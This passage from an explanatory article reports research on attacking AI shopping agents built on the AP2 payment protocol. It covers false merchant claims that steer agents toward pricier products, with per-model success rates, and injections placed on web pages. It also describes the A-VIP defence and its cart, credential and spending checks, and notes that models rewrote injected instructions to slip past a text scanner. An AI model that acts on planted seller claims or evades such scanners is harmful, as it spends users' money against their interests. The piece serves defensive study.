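A transaction is valid if the right parties approved it and its details match what they signed. The decision behind it is sound if the user would still want the purchase after learning the relevant facts. AP2's signatures can establish validity, but judging whether the decision was sound requires checking whether the $40 kettle is really unavailable. The manufacturer's catalogue might settle that. Another signature from the merchant would not help, because a merchant can sign a false statement.

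### From 1.2% to 73.3%

The researchers tried the false claim on 17 Google models and one model each from OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted the claim as successful if the agent recommended the more expensive product.

| Model | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
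| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 5 refused to recommend the unfamiliar premium brand, checked availability with the merchant or suggested another option. This shows that a model can treat a seller's claim as something to verify, though asking the same merchant offers little protection if the merchant is lying. A low rate here also does not mean that a model resists false facts in general, since Claude models were among the most easily misled in the earlier experiment with an invented substance in beauty products.

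More capable models were not reliably safer. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 61.9% of the time when the researchers allowed complete answers. In earlier tests, it had appeared to resist every attack only because a length limit cut off its answers before it named a product.

Even a single model's resistance to a false claim can depend on how the claim reaches it. When the researchers pasted the claim into Google's consumer assistant, it recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials. When the assistant read the claim on a web page, each of the two most effective wordings succeeded in all 12 trials, while the same page without the claim never changed the recommendation. Shopping agents get most of their product information from web pages, so testing them only by pasting text into a chat would give misleading results.

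### What A-VIP checks

Louck and colleagues also designed a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). They assume that a merchant's text may already have deceived the model, and use a different check for each attack.

In the revised credential lookup, the agent can no longer tell the wallet which user's payment methods to fetch. It sends a session identifier, and the wallet looks up the user who signed in. The wallet then issues a single-use token tied to that session, the cart and the merchant. An automated search of every possible sequence of steps in a small model of the system found no way to obtain another user's details. An ordinary access check at the wallet would also stop this leak, but the token also prevents another merchant from using the approval.

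The shopping software saves each product and price when the merchant displays them. It later rejects a cart that has an item that was not displayed, a changed price, a wrong total or a different payee. In the tests, this check caught all seven types of altered cart. The saved listing has to stay in ordinary software that the language model cannot change, because a deceived model might alter it.

If the user gave no budget and the agent chooses a product that costs more than the cheapest one that fits the request, the software asks the user to confirm. Of the three checks, only this one addresses the false claim about the kettle.

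The cart check raised no false alarms on 68 carts, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 5%. Real shops might also cause problems that a small test would miss, because the software accepts taxes, delivery charges and discounts only if they appear as separate lines that the merchant displayed or the user authorised.

Those 68 carts came from successful attacks that used a false claim. The cart check accepted them all, as expected, and the spending check prompted the user about each one. The drawback was unnecessary prompts on honest requests. Of the 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice, the software asked for confirmation in all 16 that had no budget and in none of the eight that did.

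Louck and colleagues argue that stating a budget removes this inconvenience without weakening the protection. But if the user sets a budget of $60, the $55 kettle falls within it, and the rule as they describe it triggers no question. A user who wants protection from this attack would need to be asked about the $15 difference even when both products are within budget. The check also doesn't catch a worse product at the same price, and it helps only if the user investigates the claim before approving.

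A-VIP also has a text scanner, but only as a secondary defence. The scanner wrongly blocked 12% of a small set of difficult but harmless texts, and language models that could see its verdicts rewrote many of the injected instructions to get past it.

### Limits that a developer left empty

AP2's signed limits can bound the loss from these attacks only if someone sets them. Louck and colleagues found that one of AP2's two sample agents, the one for purchases with the user present, sets none. AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as having no violations, so every purchase passes.

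The omission is less serious than it would be if the user were absent, because this user sees the final cart. Still, developers often start from sample code, and a company that adapted this agent to buy without supervision could easily forget to add limits. Ross Anderson complained of a related problem with chip cards in a blog post quoted by Schneier (2010) in *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against Chip and PIN*. None of the specifications, he wrote, listed all the checks a bank needed to make, so hundreds of banks "independently get it wrong" while assuming that the shared standard protects them.

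The sample agent for absent users does set limits on payees and amounts. Louck and colleagues applied those limits to the results of successful attacks on 27 models:

| Result of the attack | Number | What the limits would do |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the attacker's account | 634 | Reject all |
| A higher price than the one displayed | 534 | Reject all, if the maximum equals the requested price |
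| An unwanted extra item at no change in the total | 597 | Accept all |
| A more expensive product | 567 | Reject all with a tight maximum, but not with a generous one |

These figures support the view of AP2's designers on the attacks that would probably cost users most. A list of permitted payees stopped every redirected payment without anyone having to detect the deception. With a maximum amount, the user also knows in advance the most a single purchase can cost, which they could not learn from a language model's success rate.

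The critics are right that a purchase within the limits can still be wrong, like the poor $115 pair of running shoes. The camera example is more serious because the false claim raised the limit itself. The promised limit is useful only if it comes from the user's own request.

### How often such attacks would happen

A proof-of-concept attack can show that a flaw exists and help engineers test a repair. But like the earlier experiments on agents, it can't show how often users will encounter the attack, because the researchers supply it themselves.

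The attack that exploited the missing PIN check worked at real shops in 2010, and Bond and colleagues reported in 2014 that criminals had gone on trial in France for using it. They estimated the known losses at around a million euros, from one or two incidents. British payment fraud alone exceeded £400 million a year during that period, mostly from simpler methods such as using stolen card numbers online.

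Even that comparison has a weakness, because the British figures left out losses that banks blamed on customers. If a bank assumed that nobody could use a card without its PIN, it recorded a victim of this attack as careless or dishonest, so the fraud did not appear in the statistics.

A false product description would be much easier to use widely than the attack on chip cards because it requires no stolen card or special equipment. Most sellers may still decide that a few extra dollars per sale are not worth the risk of losing their account. Payment records alone will not show how many sellers lie, because an agent that buys the $55 kettle after reading a false description leaves the same valid mandate and receipt as one whose user wanted that kettle.
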